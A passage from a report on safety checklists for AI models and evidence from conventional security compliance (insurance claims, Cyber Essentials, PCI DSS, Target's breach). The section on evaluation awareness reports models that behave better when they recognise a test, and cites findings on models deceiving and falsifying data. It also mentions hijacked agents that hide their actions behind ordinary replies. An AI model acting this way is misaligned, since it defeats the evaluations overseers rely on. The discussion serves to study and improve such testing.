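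### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score can also rise without any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) studies how often this happens. The title refers to presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability suites, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They adjusted the scores so that each suite had the same average and spread, then calculated the weighted combination that best separated the models:

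capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

Here *B* is the table of adjusted scores, with one row per model, and PC₁ is the list of weights, known as the first principal component. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. The researchers then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety suite. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less safe.

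| Safety suite | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

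For comparison, the capability suites had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A checklist that required a minimum score on ETHICS would therefore mostly be testing capability, and the developer's next, larger model might well pass without any work on its behaviour. The improvement could still be real, since a model that knows more probably repeats fewer misconceptions. But the negative result for MACHIAVELLI suggests that recognising the right action in a quiz is different from taking it.

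A low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety suite good, either, because a badly designed test might not correlate with anything. The models in the study are now old, and the individual figures may have changed. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety suite, and a checklist author could easily ask for that figure.

### Secret test items

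The usual way to prevent developers from training models on the test is to keep the questions secret, as NIST does in its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which began in July 2026. Under the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations supply datasets that nobody else can see, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests and publishes scores with a measure of their uncertainty.

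The programme began with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, all three tests involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so none measures refusals or resistance to prompt injection. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually but gives no dates, and for now it can accept very few new tests or models. If a checklist required this kind of testing today, models would have to queue for it.

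Keeping test questions secret causes other problems. Somebody has to write new questions and guard them, and outsiders can't inspect them for faults. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the assessor has to send the questions there, where the developer could record them. In March, NIST's AI centre agreed to study ways to avoid this with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing on confidential data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a research project, not a service assessors can use now.

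Keeping the test questions secret solves only part of the problem. The questions stay the same even when attackers adapt, and a model that has never seen a question may still recognise it as a test question.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model might notice that a company in the scenario has an implausible name or that a password is too conveniently in view. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, the test result will be too favourable.

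Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises a share *a* of tests, the assessor will measure:

measured rate = (1 − *a*) × 5%

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 1%. If the next version recognises 90%, the measured rate will fall to 0.5%, and the developer may report that misbehaviour has halved, even though the rate in real use is still 5%.

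Nobody knows how closely real models match this example. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could not rule out that this was partly because the model was aware of being tested. Anthropic still judged the model safe but called for more realistic tests.

Anthropic later tried to measure the effect directly in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness. The model then cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful system prompts, while most other results changed little, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. The experiment doesn't distinguish between two explanations. The model may behave worse when it treats a situation as real. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how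 it detects suspicious requests, in which case it would be just as careful with a real criminal.

It isn't enough to read a model's written reasoning for signs of awareness. Figures for Claude Mythos Preview, summarised by hugobowne in *Evaluation Awareness*, combine that reasoning with measurements of the model's internal activity:

| Sign of awareness | Share of turns in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
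| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Internal only | 6.5% |
| Written only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

In about six in seven of the turns with a clear sign of awareness, the model wrote nothing about it. An assessor with only API access would have missed these turns, since the internal measurements require access to the model itself. The measurements are also fairly new, and nobody can be sure how many cases they miss.

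Later system cards from 2026 report the same difficulty. Anthropic reports significant rates of awareness of being tested in Mythos 5, which the model does not always put into words, and says that Sonnet 5 expressed such awareness in writing significantly more than earlier models did. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lists evaluation awareness among the limits on its alignment results. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Apollo found that Astra falsified data much less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but recognised tests substantially more often. Astra may well be more honest, but it may also just be better at spotting tests.

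More realistic tests should help. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Tasks from real work probably give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones do. But an outside assessor would need the developer's private records to repeat the simulation, and the result depends on how well the flagging system works.

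### Monitoring after release

Monitoring a model in real use avoids the need to simulate that use. OpenAI says in its Astra card that it is broadly deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour. Its *Path to Astra* describes further protection against cyber abuse, including software that classifies activity in real time and later analysis to find abuse that got through.

David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, which may mean recording the model's full input and output and every tool it uses. Attackers usually need several tries, so a run of failed tool calls can reveal an attack before it succeeds. The logs have to include actions because a hijacked agent can still give its user an ordinary reply, as the Gray Swan contest showed.

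Monitoring requires storage, staff and access to possibly private customer data. It also produces false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags one action in 1,000, a service that carries out a million actions a day will generate about 1,000 false alerts daily. A less sensitive monitor would produce fewer false alerts but miss more real attacks.

A checklist can require a company to keep logs, review alerts within a set time and retest the model after an incident, and an assessor could verify each from records. But an alert may come after an agent has sent data or deleted files, which is a reason to keep human approval for irreversible actions. And a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor the copies that other people run on their own computers.

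## Do organisations that follow security checklists suffer fewer incidents?

Checklists for AI models are too new to have a record of preventing incidents. But organisations have followed ordinary security checklists for more than 20 years, and insurers know which of their customers later made a claim. Firms with hardened systems and prompt patching seem to suffer fewer incidents. It is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from these measures and how much from the kind of firm that adopts them.

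### Studies of real incidents

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from academia. The reviewers accepted a study only if it used data from real systems facing real attackers and compared security measures with an outcome that matters to the whole organisation, such as an insurance claim. The studies measured different things in different ways, so the reviewers could not average the 128 results they extracted and instead looked for measures that repeatedly ranked near the top across the studies.

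Reducing the attack surface, which is everything an attacker can reach, came first. Firms do this by hardening their systems, closing network ports and switching off services they don't need. Fast patching came second. Coalition, an insurer, found that customers with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim. Customers running software that its vendor no longer patches were 3.69 times as likely to make one.

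The first of these findings partly reflects company size. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Another insurance study found that revenue was the best predictor of a claim. Because hardening doesn't make a company smaller, the case for it has to rest on studies of things that companies can change.

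The largest such effect comes from the insurance broker Marsh, which compared organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. For each control it calculated:

ratio = chance of a claim after answering "no" ÷ chance of a claim after answering "yes"

A ratio of 2 means that organisations without the control were twice as likely to claim. The last column converts Marsh's ratios, as Woods and Seymour report them, into the difference for those that answered "yes":

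| Control | Ratio | Claims among "yes" organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | 82% lower |
| Restricting powerful accounts (privileged access management) | 2.92 | 66% lower |
| Monitoring of laptops, servers and other devices | 2.23 | 55% lower |
| Security training | 1.76 | 43% lower |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% lower |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | 31% lower |

The ratio for hardening is well above the other ten. But organisations were asked only whether they used "hardening techniques", so we don't know which settings they had changed. The highest of eleven results is also usually partly due to luck, so a repeat of the study would probably find a smaller ratio.

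Gandal and colleagues surveyed Israeli firms about six basic security measures: a strong password policy, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, software that detects attacks on individual devices, no unsupported software, and encryption. Among firms with all six, 42% reported a cyberattack in the past year, compared with 80% of the others, a ratio of about 1.9 in Marsh's terms. The firms reported their own controls and attacks, and a firm with good detection software may notice attacks that another firm misses. If so, the survey would understate the benefit of the measures.

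### Why multi-factor authentication came last

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Microsoft found that MFA reduced the risk of compromise for individual accounts by 99%, but in Marsh's data it had the weakest effect of the eleven controls.

Woods and Seymour suggest that MFA loses some of its value when a company rolls it out inconsistently. This is plausible, but it probably can't explain the whole gap. If every claim began with a hijacked account and every account faced the same risk, a company with MFA on 90% of its accounts would still have 89% fewer claims. A company would have to leave about two-thirds of its accounts unprotected to have only 31% fewer. Attackers look for unprotected accounts, though, so patchy coverage reduces the benefit of MFA more than this calculation suggests.

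The attackers may also differ, since Marsh's clients may include more large companies that skilled attackers target. A study of Google accounts found that prompts on a user's own device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks.

A simpler explanation is that many claims don't involve a stolen password. If 31% of claims began with one, MFA could stop nearly all of those and total claims would still fall by only about 31%. Both figures could then be correct, because one is for an account and the other is for a whole company.

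### Safer settings or better-run firms?

Companies that harden their systems probably do many other things well, and those other things may prevent some incidents. In one result from the review, 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA has no obvious effect on whether a company can restore its files after an attack. Woods and Seymour think the likely reason for the difference is that companies with MFA have more mature security in general.

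How much of Marsh's results could good management explain? Imagine that a control prevents nothing at all. Half of all firms are well run and half are badly run, and the well-run ones are more likely to have the control. Marsh's method would still produce a ratio above 1:

| Well-run firms with the control | Badly run firms with the control | Claims by badly run firms, relative to well-run ones | Apparent ratio |
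|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 3 times as many | 1.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 3 times as many | 2.3 |
| 90% | 10% | 14 times as many | 5.5 |

A fairly ordinary difference in how well firms are managed could account for all of MFA's 1.44. Accounting for hardening's 5.58 in the same way would take an extreme difference, with badly run firms filing claims 14 times as often as well-run ones and almost never hardening their systems. Hardening therefore probably prevents some incidents, although the true reduction is likely smaller than 82%.

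Other differences between firms skew the results the opposite way. Financial firms invest heavily in the top controls and still suffer many attacks, because criminals target them more. A comparison that ignored the type of business would therefore make good controls look useless.

Most of the studies come from companies and had no outside peer review, and a vendor is unlikely to publish evidence that its own product doesn't work. Woods and Seymour find it somewhat reassuring that an IT department can carry out the top-ranked measures by following free public guidance. If commercial interests had shaped the ranking, products would presumably have ranked higher.

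### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials, a national scheme launched in the UK in 2014, certifies organisations against a short checklist covering firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection, and security updates. For the basic certificate, an outside body reviews the organisation's self-assessment. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent technical tests. Certificates last a year.

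The choice of controls was based on real attacks. Anne W writes in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that a forerunner of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) investigated attacks on several large organisations and concluded that one or more of five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. This is a sensible way to write a checklist, but the conclusion is a judgement made afterwards about a few cases.

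Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, is the most detailed study of the scheme's effects. The evaluators surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one, and relied mainly on what organisations thought of the scheme. They did not try to measure whether certified organisations suffered fewer successful attacks, because attacks may be rare and victims may not admit to them.

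Among certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. However, organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security. The evaluators thought these organisations were probably overconfident, but the same could be true of certificate holders.

The survey also asked certificate holders how far they would have adopted each group of controls without the scheme, and their average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If they were right, certification changed little, and any low rate of incidents among them mostly reflects the sort of organisation that gets certified. But they may have overestimated what they would have done. One large business told the interviewers that Cyber Essentials had alerted it to 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life, which nobody would otherwise have been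 watching. Coalition's figures on unsupported software suggest that finding them was useful.

### Where the 92% comes from

Ministers usually defend the scheme with a number from insurance. In October 2024 Feryal Clark, the cyber security minister, said that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make a claim. According to the text of her speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security. The figure has grown over the years:

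| Year | Published figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Certified small and medium-sized firms are 60% less likely to need to claim | Not stated |
| 2023 | 80% fewer claims | Organisations with the same policy and no certificate |
| 2024 | 92% fewer claims | Organisations without a certificate |

The first figure appears in an infographic from NCSC (2022). Pye Tait Consulting quote the second from the following year's review, which used claims from 2022. The third is in *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) by IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government.

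Anne W, who heads industry assurance at the NCSC, attributes the 92% figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with a certificate. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* names the UK arm of American International Group (AIG) as the underwriter and Sutcliffe & Co as the broker administering the policy, so the figure probably comes from one of them. Neither Anne W nor IASME's announcement gives the number of claims or the method. DSIT, the government department responsible for the scheme, repeated the figure in its *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025), citing statistics on certificates and the scheme's web page in a footnote.

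The choice of comparison group is a serious problem. The free cover comes with certification, so uncertified organisations with the same policy presumably paid for it. They may have done so because they expected to need it, and they know they have it. Assured (2025) reports that one in five security decision-makers in a government study did not know whether their organisation had a policy. A firm that received £25,000 of cover with its certificate could easily forget about it and so not claim after an incident.

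According to Assured, the same government study also found that organisations often thought a claim was not worth making, partly because their premiums might rise. Claims therefore undercount incidents, and the share that goes unclaimed could differ between the two groups.

The increase from 60% to 92% might be due to small numbers of claims. Suppose the certified firms would have made 25 claims in a year at the other firms' rate. Ten claims would be a 60% reduction and two would be a 92% reduction, so a difference of eight claims could account for the whole increase. With only two claims, the 95% range for the reduction would run from about 71% to 99%, so chance alone would not explain away the effect. A larger sample would narrow that range but would not remove any bias from the choice of comparison group.

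The 92% is also surprisingly large. It corresponds to a ratio of 12.5, more than twice Marsh's figure for hardening and over six times the ratio for Gandal's six measures, which overlap a good deal with Cyber Essentials. The figures needn't agree, because they measure different outcomes and the free policy goes only to organisations with a turnover under £20 million. But it would be odd for a short list of basic controls to work so much better than similar controls did elsewhere. Differences between the two groups of policyholders could well explain much of the gap.

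Comparing certified businesses with uncertified ones would understate what the scheme's controls do, because many uncertified businesses must have the same controls. Pye Tait Consulting cite a national survey in which 20% of businesses said they followed all five groups of controls, while The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations have a certificate. However, when so few organisations certify, those that do are unlikely to be typical.

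The government cannot tell from its own records whether certified organisations suffer fewer incidents. In December 2025 a minister told Parliament that it holds no data on whether certified organisations had reported an incident in the previous year, and cited the 92% figure instead (Narayan, 2025, *Cybercrime*). In an earlier written answer, published by Parallel Parliament, the government said it also did not know how many payouts the bundled insurance made each year.

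In the same speech, Clark also said that organisations which require Cyber Essentials of their suppliers "experience fewer third party cyber incidents", according to SC Magazine UK. Pye Tait Consulting, whose report came out the same day, had asked 315 certificate holders whether they had noticed such a reduction. Only 8% had, while 35% had not and 57% couldn't say. IASME's summary includes a favourable case from the wealth manager St James's Place, which requires Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of advisers and reports around 80% fewer security incidents. This is the company's account of its own policy, and other changes over the same period may have contributed to the reduction.

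National trends are weak evidence on whether following checklists reduces incidents. Between the third and fourth waves of the government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, the share of businesses with Cyber Essentials Plus rose from 9% to 15%, while the share of affected businesses reporting any impact from an incident fell from 54% to 36%. If certification also rose by six points among affected businesses, and the new certificates prevented every impact, they would explain at most about six points of the 18-point fall, so something else must have caused most of it.

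### Counting vulnerabilities and techniques

Official accounts of Cyber Essentials also cite research by Such and colleagues, the source of the claim that the scheme's controls deal with 98.5% of vulnerabilities. The researchers randomly selected 200 known vulnerabilities and worked out which could affect typical small firms. Woods and Seymour say these firms were four hypothetical companies, while Pye Tait Consulting says the study surveyed 20 real ones in four sectors. The researchers found that 137 of the vulnerabilities applied to at least one firm. The controls fully mitigated about 69% of these, partly mitigated another 29%, and did not mitigate the other two.

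The 98.5% includes partial protection. The researchers also assumed that firms install patches on time, which many do not, and Woods and Seymour object that attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random. Criminals only ever exploit about 5% of them. At that rate, attackers would use about seven of the 137 in the study. If those seven included both of the unmitigated vulnerabilities, the controls would have missed more than a quarter of what attackers use, but if they included neither, the controls would have at least partly mitigated all seven. The study involved no attackers, so it can't show which is the case.

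CIS takes a similar approach to its own catalogue in its Community Defense Model. The model starts from ATT&CK, a public list of attackers' techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE. CIS staff and volunteer experts decide which safeguards in the CIS Controls defend against each technique, then count the techniques covered. The full set covers 86%, and the basic group that CIS recommends to every organisation covers 74%.

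Like the mapping of Windows 10 settings described earlier, this shows only which techniques the safeguards could disrupt, not that 86% of attacks on a company would fail. The model gives every technique equal weight, however often criminals use it, and counts each safeguard as either present or absent, although the MFA results suggest that coverage matters. CIS did not study actual incidents, so the model could not have shown that the safeguards fail.

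The CIS analysis is useful for deciding what to do first. It found that a process for secure configuration was the most effective single safeguard against the five most common types of attack. Woods and Seymour's review reached much the same conclusion from data on insurance claims and infections, without using ATT&CK. CIS has an interest in promoting secure configuration because it publishes the benchmarks, but the insurers in the review do not.

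### Would it help to require hardening?

The incident studies support hardening, which CIS Benchmarks prescribe, but they may not justify making such lists compulsory. Woods and Seymour think that policies mandating specific controls are "unlikely to result in risk reduction", because how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. Their best example is patching. Nearly every company installs patches eventually, but how quickly it does so predicts claims.

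They also point out that a crude rule can waste effort. A law requiring companies to fix every vulnerability within a set number of days would make them spend most of their time on the 95% that nobody ever exploits. They prefer public services such as the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, which helps administrators decide what to patch first.

Their doubt about mandates is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. The largest effect in Marsh's study, 5.58, comes from a yes/no answer, as does the result on unsupported software. If the mere presence of a control told us little, these should have been among the weaker findings. Organisations that answered "yes" may have hardened their systems especially well, but the questionnaire can't show whether they did.

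A settings list is also more specific than the mandates under criticism. "Use hardening techniques" lets the company decide nearly everything, whereas the root-login item names a setting, a value and a test. A scanner would find the servers that administrators had missed. Similarly uneven implementation may have weakened MFA. A checklist could also set deadlines, such as requiring a company to fix any vulnerability in the government's catalogue within 14 days, and an assessor could check the dates.

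In studies that scanned companies' networks from outside, individual settings predicted very little about incidents, while scores that combined many settings predicted much more. One explanation is that small protections add up, in which case requiring all of them should reduce incidents. The other is that careful administrators tend to get high scores and also take many precautions that an outside scan can't detect. In that case, a company forced to change its settings might see little benefit, because its administrators would not necessarily become more careful.

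Both explanations predict fewer incidents at companies that chose to harden their systems, which are mostly the ones in these studies. They differ on companies that were required to harden theirs. Cyber Essentials could be used to test this, since 35% of the certificate holders surveyed by Pye Tait Consulting first got certified mainly because a government contract required it. If their incidents fell after certification, while those of similar companies without such contracts did not, that would be good evidence that requiring certification reduces incidents. If only companies that volunteered had fewer incidents, that would suggest that most of the effect comes from careful companies being more likely to get certified.

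Random selection would be better still. IASME says that a programme helped 311 small and vulnerable organisations reach Cyber Essentials Plus for free. When a programme like that has more applicants than places, the government could allocate the places by lottery, then compare incidents among the funded and unfunded applicants a few years later. With only 311 organisations in each group, though, the trial could probably detect only a large effect. If 5% of the unfunded group had a serious incident in a year, that would be about 16 organisations. Reducing that by a third would mean only about five fewer in the funded group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

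## Why can a fully compliant organisation still be insecure?

An organisation that meets every requirement can still be easy to attack, even if the checklist reduces incidents on average. The requirements may contain mistakes or cover only part of the network, and a company that passed in September may be much less secure by November.

### Reading the rules for faults

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, looked for security problems in organisations that follow a standard to the letter. They examined three US standards: IRS Publication 1075 for federal tax data, PCI DSS for payment-card data, and CIP 007-6 for computer systems in the electricity grid. Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience, read the tax standard line by line. Four of them also read the electricity standard, and three read the card standard. They kept a problem only if everyone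 agreed on it.

| Standard | Controls | Problems | Problems per 100 controls | Rated high or extremely high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 26 | 15 |
| PCI DSS 3.2 | 851 | 46 | 5 | 8 |
| CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 27 | 5 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 12 | 28 |

The paper calls CIP 007-6 the strongest of the three, partly because it had the fewest problems. But it is also by far the shortest, and it has about as many problems per control as the tax standard.

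The researchers sorted the problems by root cause. These examples all come from the tax standard:

| Root cause | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-defined process (missing instructions) | 76 | Staff must list the devices on the network but need not compare the list with the devices that should be there, so an attacker's machine could end up on it. |
| Data vulnerability (following the rule exposes data) | 45 | After a break-in, staff may restore a backup without checking whether the attacker had already infected it. |
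| Ambiguous specification | 24 | Access policies need a review after any "significant change", but the standard doesn't define the term or name a reviewer. |
| Unenforceable control | 3 | Employees may handle tax data at home, where they can't realistically provide the required guards and badge-controlled doors. |

A few requirements can make an organisation less secure than it would be with no rule. The tax standard required regular password changes, which encourage people to write their new passwords down near their desks. Two PCI DSS audit checks applied only to companies with certain optional safeguards, so a company could avoid failing a check by not installing the safeguard.

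Four compliance experts reviewed 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected three. The sample deliberately included most of the serious problems, so these proportions may not hold for all 148. The experts confirmed 35 of the 40 problems they reviewed in the tax and card standards, but only one of nine in the electricity standard. The electricity expert had helped write the CIP standards, which may have made him more lenient. He also reasonably objected that other CIP standards provide some of the missing protection and that the researchers had assessed this one alone.

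Some of the rejected problems could still affect other organisations. The tax standard doesn't protect the names of a taxpayer's spouse and children. Two officials at New York City Cyber Command rejected this as a problem because their organisation encrypts entire tax records. The standard doesn't require this encryption, so another organisation could comply and leave the names exposed.

Stevens and colleagues then tried to report their findings. Software flaws have an established reporting process that gives each one a number in a public database, but the team found no equivalent for standards. US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, replied that the numbers were only for flaws in specific software. The researchers tried to reach the IRS nine times over three months and received only automated replies. Some staff at the Department of Homeland Security were interested, but the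 department's external affairs office told them to stop communicating with the researchers.

They had more success with the card industry, which they reached through a member of its standards council. They learned that the draft of version 4 already included one of their recommendations. NIST also listened. About half of the problems in the tax standard were in a section that the IRS had copied from an old edition of NIST's SP 800-53, which NIST had since updated twice. AI overlays based on that catalogue could become outdated in the same way if they aren't revised when it changes.

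### A rule's path from drafting to audit

*The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 US professionals about NERC CIP, the family of mandatory electricity standards that includes CIP 007-6. Nineteen had implemented the standards, 11 had helped draft them and eight had audited compliance with them. All 22 thought the standards were a useful baseline. The interviews focused on difficulties, so they can't show how well the standards work overall.

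Volunteers with other jobs do much of the drafting, and a team of 20 can struggle to find a date when enough of them are free. The industry then votes on the text, and regulators review it. One drafter said a standard could take two to four years to come into force. Another participant gave a reason for the caution, warning that the cost of compliance could close some of the small plants that restart the grid after a blackout.

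The delay is a problem for detailed rules, which become outdated. CIP-007 requires passwords to have at least eight characters of at least three types. "Summer24" meets that requirement, although it is easy to guess. A passphrase of six random lowercase words fails it. If the words come from a list of 7,776, there are about 33 million times as many possible passphrases as passwords of eight random keyboard characters. One interviewee, a former auditor, complained that the rule excludes long, simple passphrases like these.

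Utilities must check every source of security patches at least every 35 days and document the review. Many vendors don't say which patches concern security, so staff have to work it out. Missing even one patch can be a violation. One participant said that being 99.9% effective is still non-compliant. At that rate, a utility that made 5,000 patch decisions a year would have about five violations to report, however minor.

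Thirteen participants wanted longer deadlines for tasks such as patching. This would reduce their workload, but the insurance data on unpatched software suggest it could also leave utilities exposed for longer. Sahin and colleagues recommend focusing audits on systems whose failure would do the most damage, which might save work without delaying the most important patches.

A utility has to prove all this on paper by the time of the audit. One participant recalled a company that spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly a year's work for one person. Sixteen participants said that some utilities take staff away from operations and maintenance to prepare. The electricity expert who advised Stevens and colleagues said that utilities also have a reason not to look harder for weaknesses, because NERC may fine them for violations they report themselves.

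### Less to inspect, and time to prepare

An organisation can make an audit easier by reducing the number of systems the audit covers. PCI DSS 3.2 concentrated on the part of a network that held card data. Separating that part from the rest is good practice because fewer machines can then reach the card numbers. But a company could pass while leaving the rest of its network unprotected, and an attacker who got in there could try to move into the part that held card data. Stevens and colleagues thought such an attack would seldom succeed but would do critical damage if it did.

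The same thing could happen with AI. A developer might obtain a certificate for its public chatbot while running the same model as an internal agent with access to company files. The certificate could be accurate and still not apply to the agent, which might be more dangerous than the chatbot.

Organisations also know roughly when the assessor will arrive. A card-industry assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies often delay repairs, then assign one or two people to them full-time for 30 to 40 days before an inspection. PCI DSS 3.2 required companies to correct weaknesses found in penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on their own systems, but set no deadline. If a test finds a serious flaw in January and the company fixes it in November, the company passes its December assessment even though the flaw was open for ten months.

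### Target

The US retailer Target is a well-known example of a company that was breached soon after certification. Its then chief financial officer, John Mulligan, stated in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan* (2014) that the security firm Trustwave certified Target as compliant with PCI DSS on 20 September 2013. Attackers entered the network 53 days later, on 12 November, and stole data on about 40 million payment cards and personal details of up to 70 million customers.

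The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses. The attackers stole a password from a refrigeration contractor, which probably gave them access to Target's billing system for suppliers. PCI DSS required two-factor authentication for remote access to the payment network, but the billing system wasn't technically part of that network. The attackers somehow moved from the billing system to the payment network and installed software on the tills that copied card data.

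Target's security software raised alerts on 30 November and 2 December. Its staff did not act on them and had not allowed the software to delete the malicious files automatically. They may have taken the alerts for false alarms. An assessor could have confirmed that Target had detection software without learning how the staff would respond to a real attack.

Target may not have been compliant when the attackers broke in. The Senate Commerce Committee notes that the attackers may have used a default account, which PCI DSS required companies to change, or to remove if they didn't need it. Star Tribune's *Target expects challenge from card companies over data breach* quotes a filing in which Target said it expected the card networks' investigator to claim that it had not been compliant. The breach may have happened because the standard was too weak, because Target fell out of compliance after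 September, or because the assessor missed something.

The case shows that a recently certified company can still suffer a huge breach, but not how often certified companies are breached or how many attacks the same standard prevented elsewhere.

### When a patch costs the certificate

Sometimes an organisation has to choose between staying compliant and fixing a known flaw. If a researcher finds a flaw in a cryptographic module with FIPS 140 validation, the vendor can release a patch, but the certificate covers only the old version. The patched module may lose its validated status until it passes another review, which can take months.

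A government agency that must use validated modules can either keep the old version, which is compliant but has a flaw that attackers know about, or install the patch and fail the requirement. A faster review for security fixes would make this conflict shorter but not prevent it. Stevens and colleagues cite research describing a similar problem in industrial control systems, where a patch may violate the system's certification.

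Tying a certificate to a version still makes sense, because a patch can introduce new faults. Stevens and colleagues cite a nuclear power plant that shut down in March 2008 after an update to a live system. They wanted the electricity standard to require a separate environment for testing patches.

### Retesting a model that keeps changing

AI products can change much more often than cryptographic modules. A provider may release new weights every few months and edit the system prompt or add a tool in an afternoon. Any of these changes will invalidate a certificate that covers one exact configuration, but a certificate that covers every future configuration provides little evidence about the one customers are using.

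The most cautious rule would require full retesting after every change. Suppose a provider edits its system prompt weekly and repeats specimen item 10, the test of harmful requests, each time. With 1,000 new requests per test and two people grading each reply, that means 104,000 grades a year. At a minute each, the grading alone would take more than 1,700 hours.

Frequent retesting would also cause good models to fail by chance. A model with a constant failure rate of 0.2%, which passes a single test about 95% of the time, would have about a 6% chance of passing all 52 weekly tests in a year. Providers might respond by making fewer changes, including fewer useful security fixes.

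Retesting on defined triggers would cost less. For the specimen checklist, the triggers could look like this:

| Change | Items to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights | 1–3 and 10–12, plus 4 and 5 if the weights move to different machines |
| New system prompt | 10 and 11 |
| New tool or wider permissions | 6–9 and 11, plus 10 if the model can use the tool to find information |
| New type of attack, with no change to the product | 11 |

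The triggers need to be specific. "After a significant change" would repeat the fault that Stevens and colleagues found in the tax standard. A change in the hash of the model files is a better trigger because anyone with the files can check it. The last row of the table covers cases like Gemini 4 Argon, which became easier to attack without changing. Even a good list of triggers may miss something, such as a change in the documents that a model retrieves.

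Continuous checks could catch some of what the triggers miss. Software can confirm every hour that the firewall rules and tool permissions are correct. To check behaviour, an assessor might send the model 50 new harmful requests a day and order a full test if it complies with two or more. If the model complies with 0.2% of such requests overall, this would cause about two unnecessary full tests a year. If an update raised the rate to 5%, the check would have a 72% chance of catching it on the first day. A rise to 2% would take an average of about four days to catch. The daily sample is too small to replace the full test. The assessor would also need a steady supply of requests that the developer hadn't seen.

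A sensible checklist would probably combine the two, with continuous checks of settings, a small daily sample of behaviour, and larger tests after defined events. It would also need an emergency rule to avoid the FIPS 140 problem. A developer that discovers its model will explain how to make a particular poison should be able to add a filter that day and provisionally keep its certificate. The assessor could retest within 14 days. To discourage developers from calling every update an emergency, the rule could require them to report the flaw they were fixing.

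### Would better wording solve the problem?

Many of these failures look fixable. Of the 148 problems Stevens and colleagues identified, 100 involved missing instructions or ambiguous text, so careful editing could remove many of them. They recommend that standards set deadlines, specify who is responsible for each task, and replace phrases such as "when feasible". They also propose a central database of faults in standards, similar to the one for software flaws. CIS already lets anyone open a ticket about a setting in its benchmarks, which suggests that a reporting channel is practical.

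But precise wording can also cause problems, as the password rule shows. Some participants in the electricity study wanted flexible requirements because detailed ones become outdated, while others said that small utilities needed exact instructions. Sahin and colleagues suggest making the outcome mandatory and publishing detailed steps as one optional way to achieve it. Auditors would then have to judge whether other methods worked equally well, which would bring back some of the disagreement that exact wording prevents.

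The wording of a standard also can't make a company maintain its security between audits or respond to an alert. Some weaknesses are expensive to remove. Old equipment in a power station may be unable to check who is using it, and replacing it could cost millions of dollars. Stevens and colleagues would put these systems in a separate category that carries no penalty but makes clear that they are insecure, instead of marking them "compliant".

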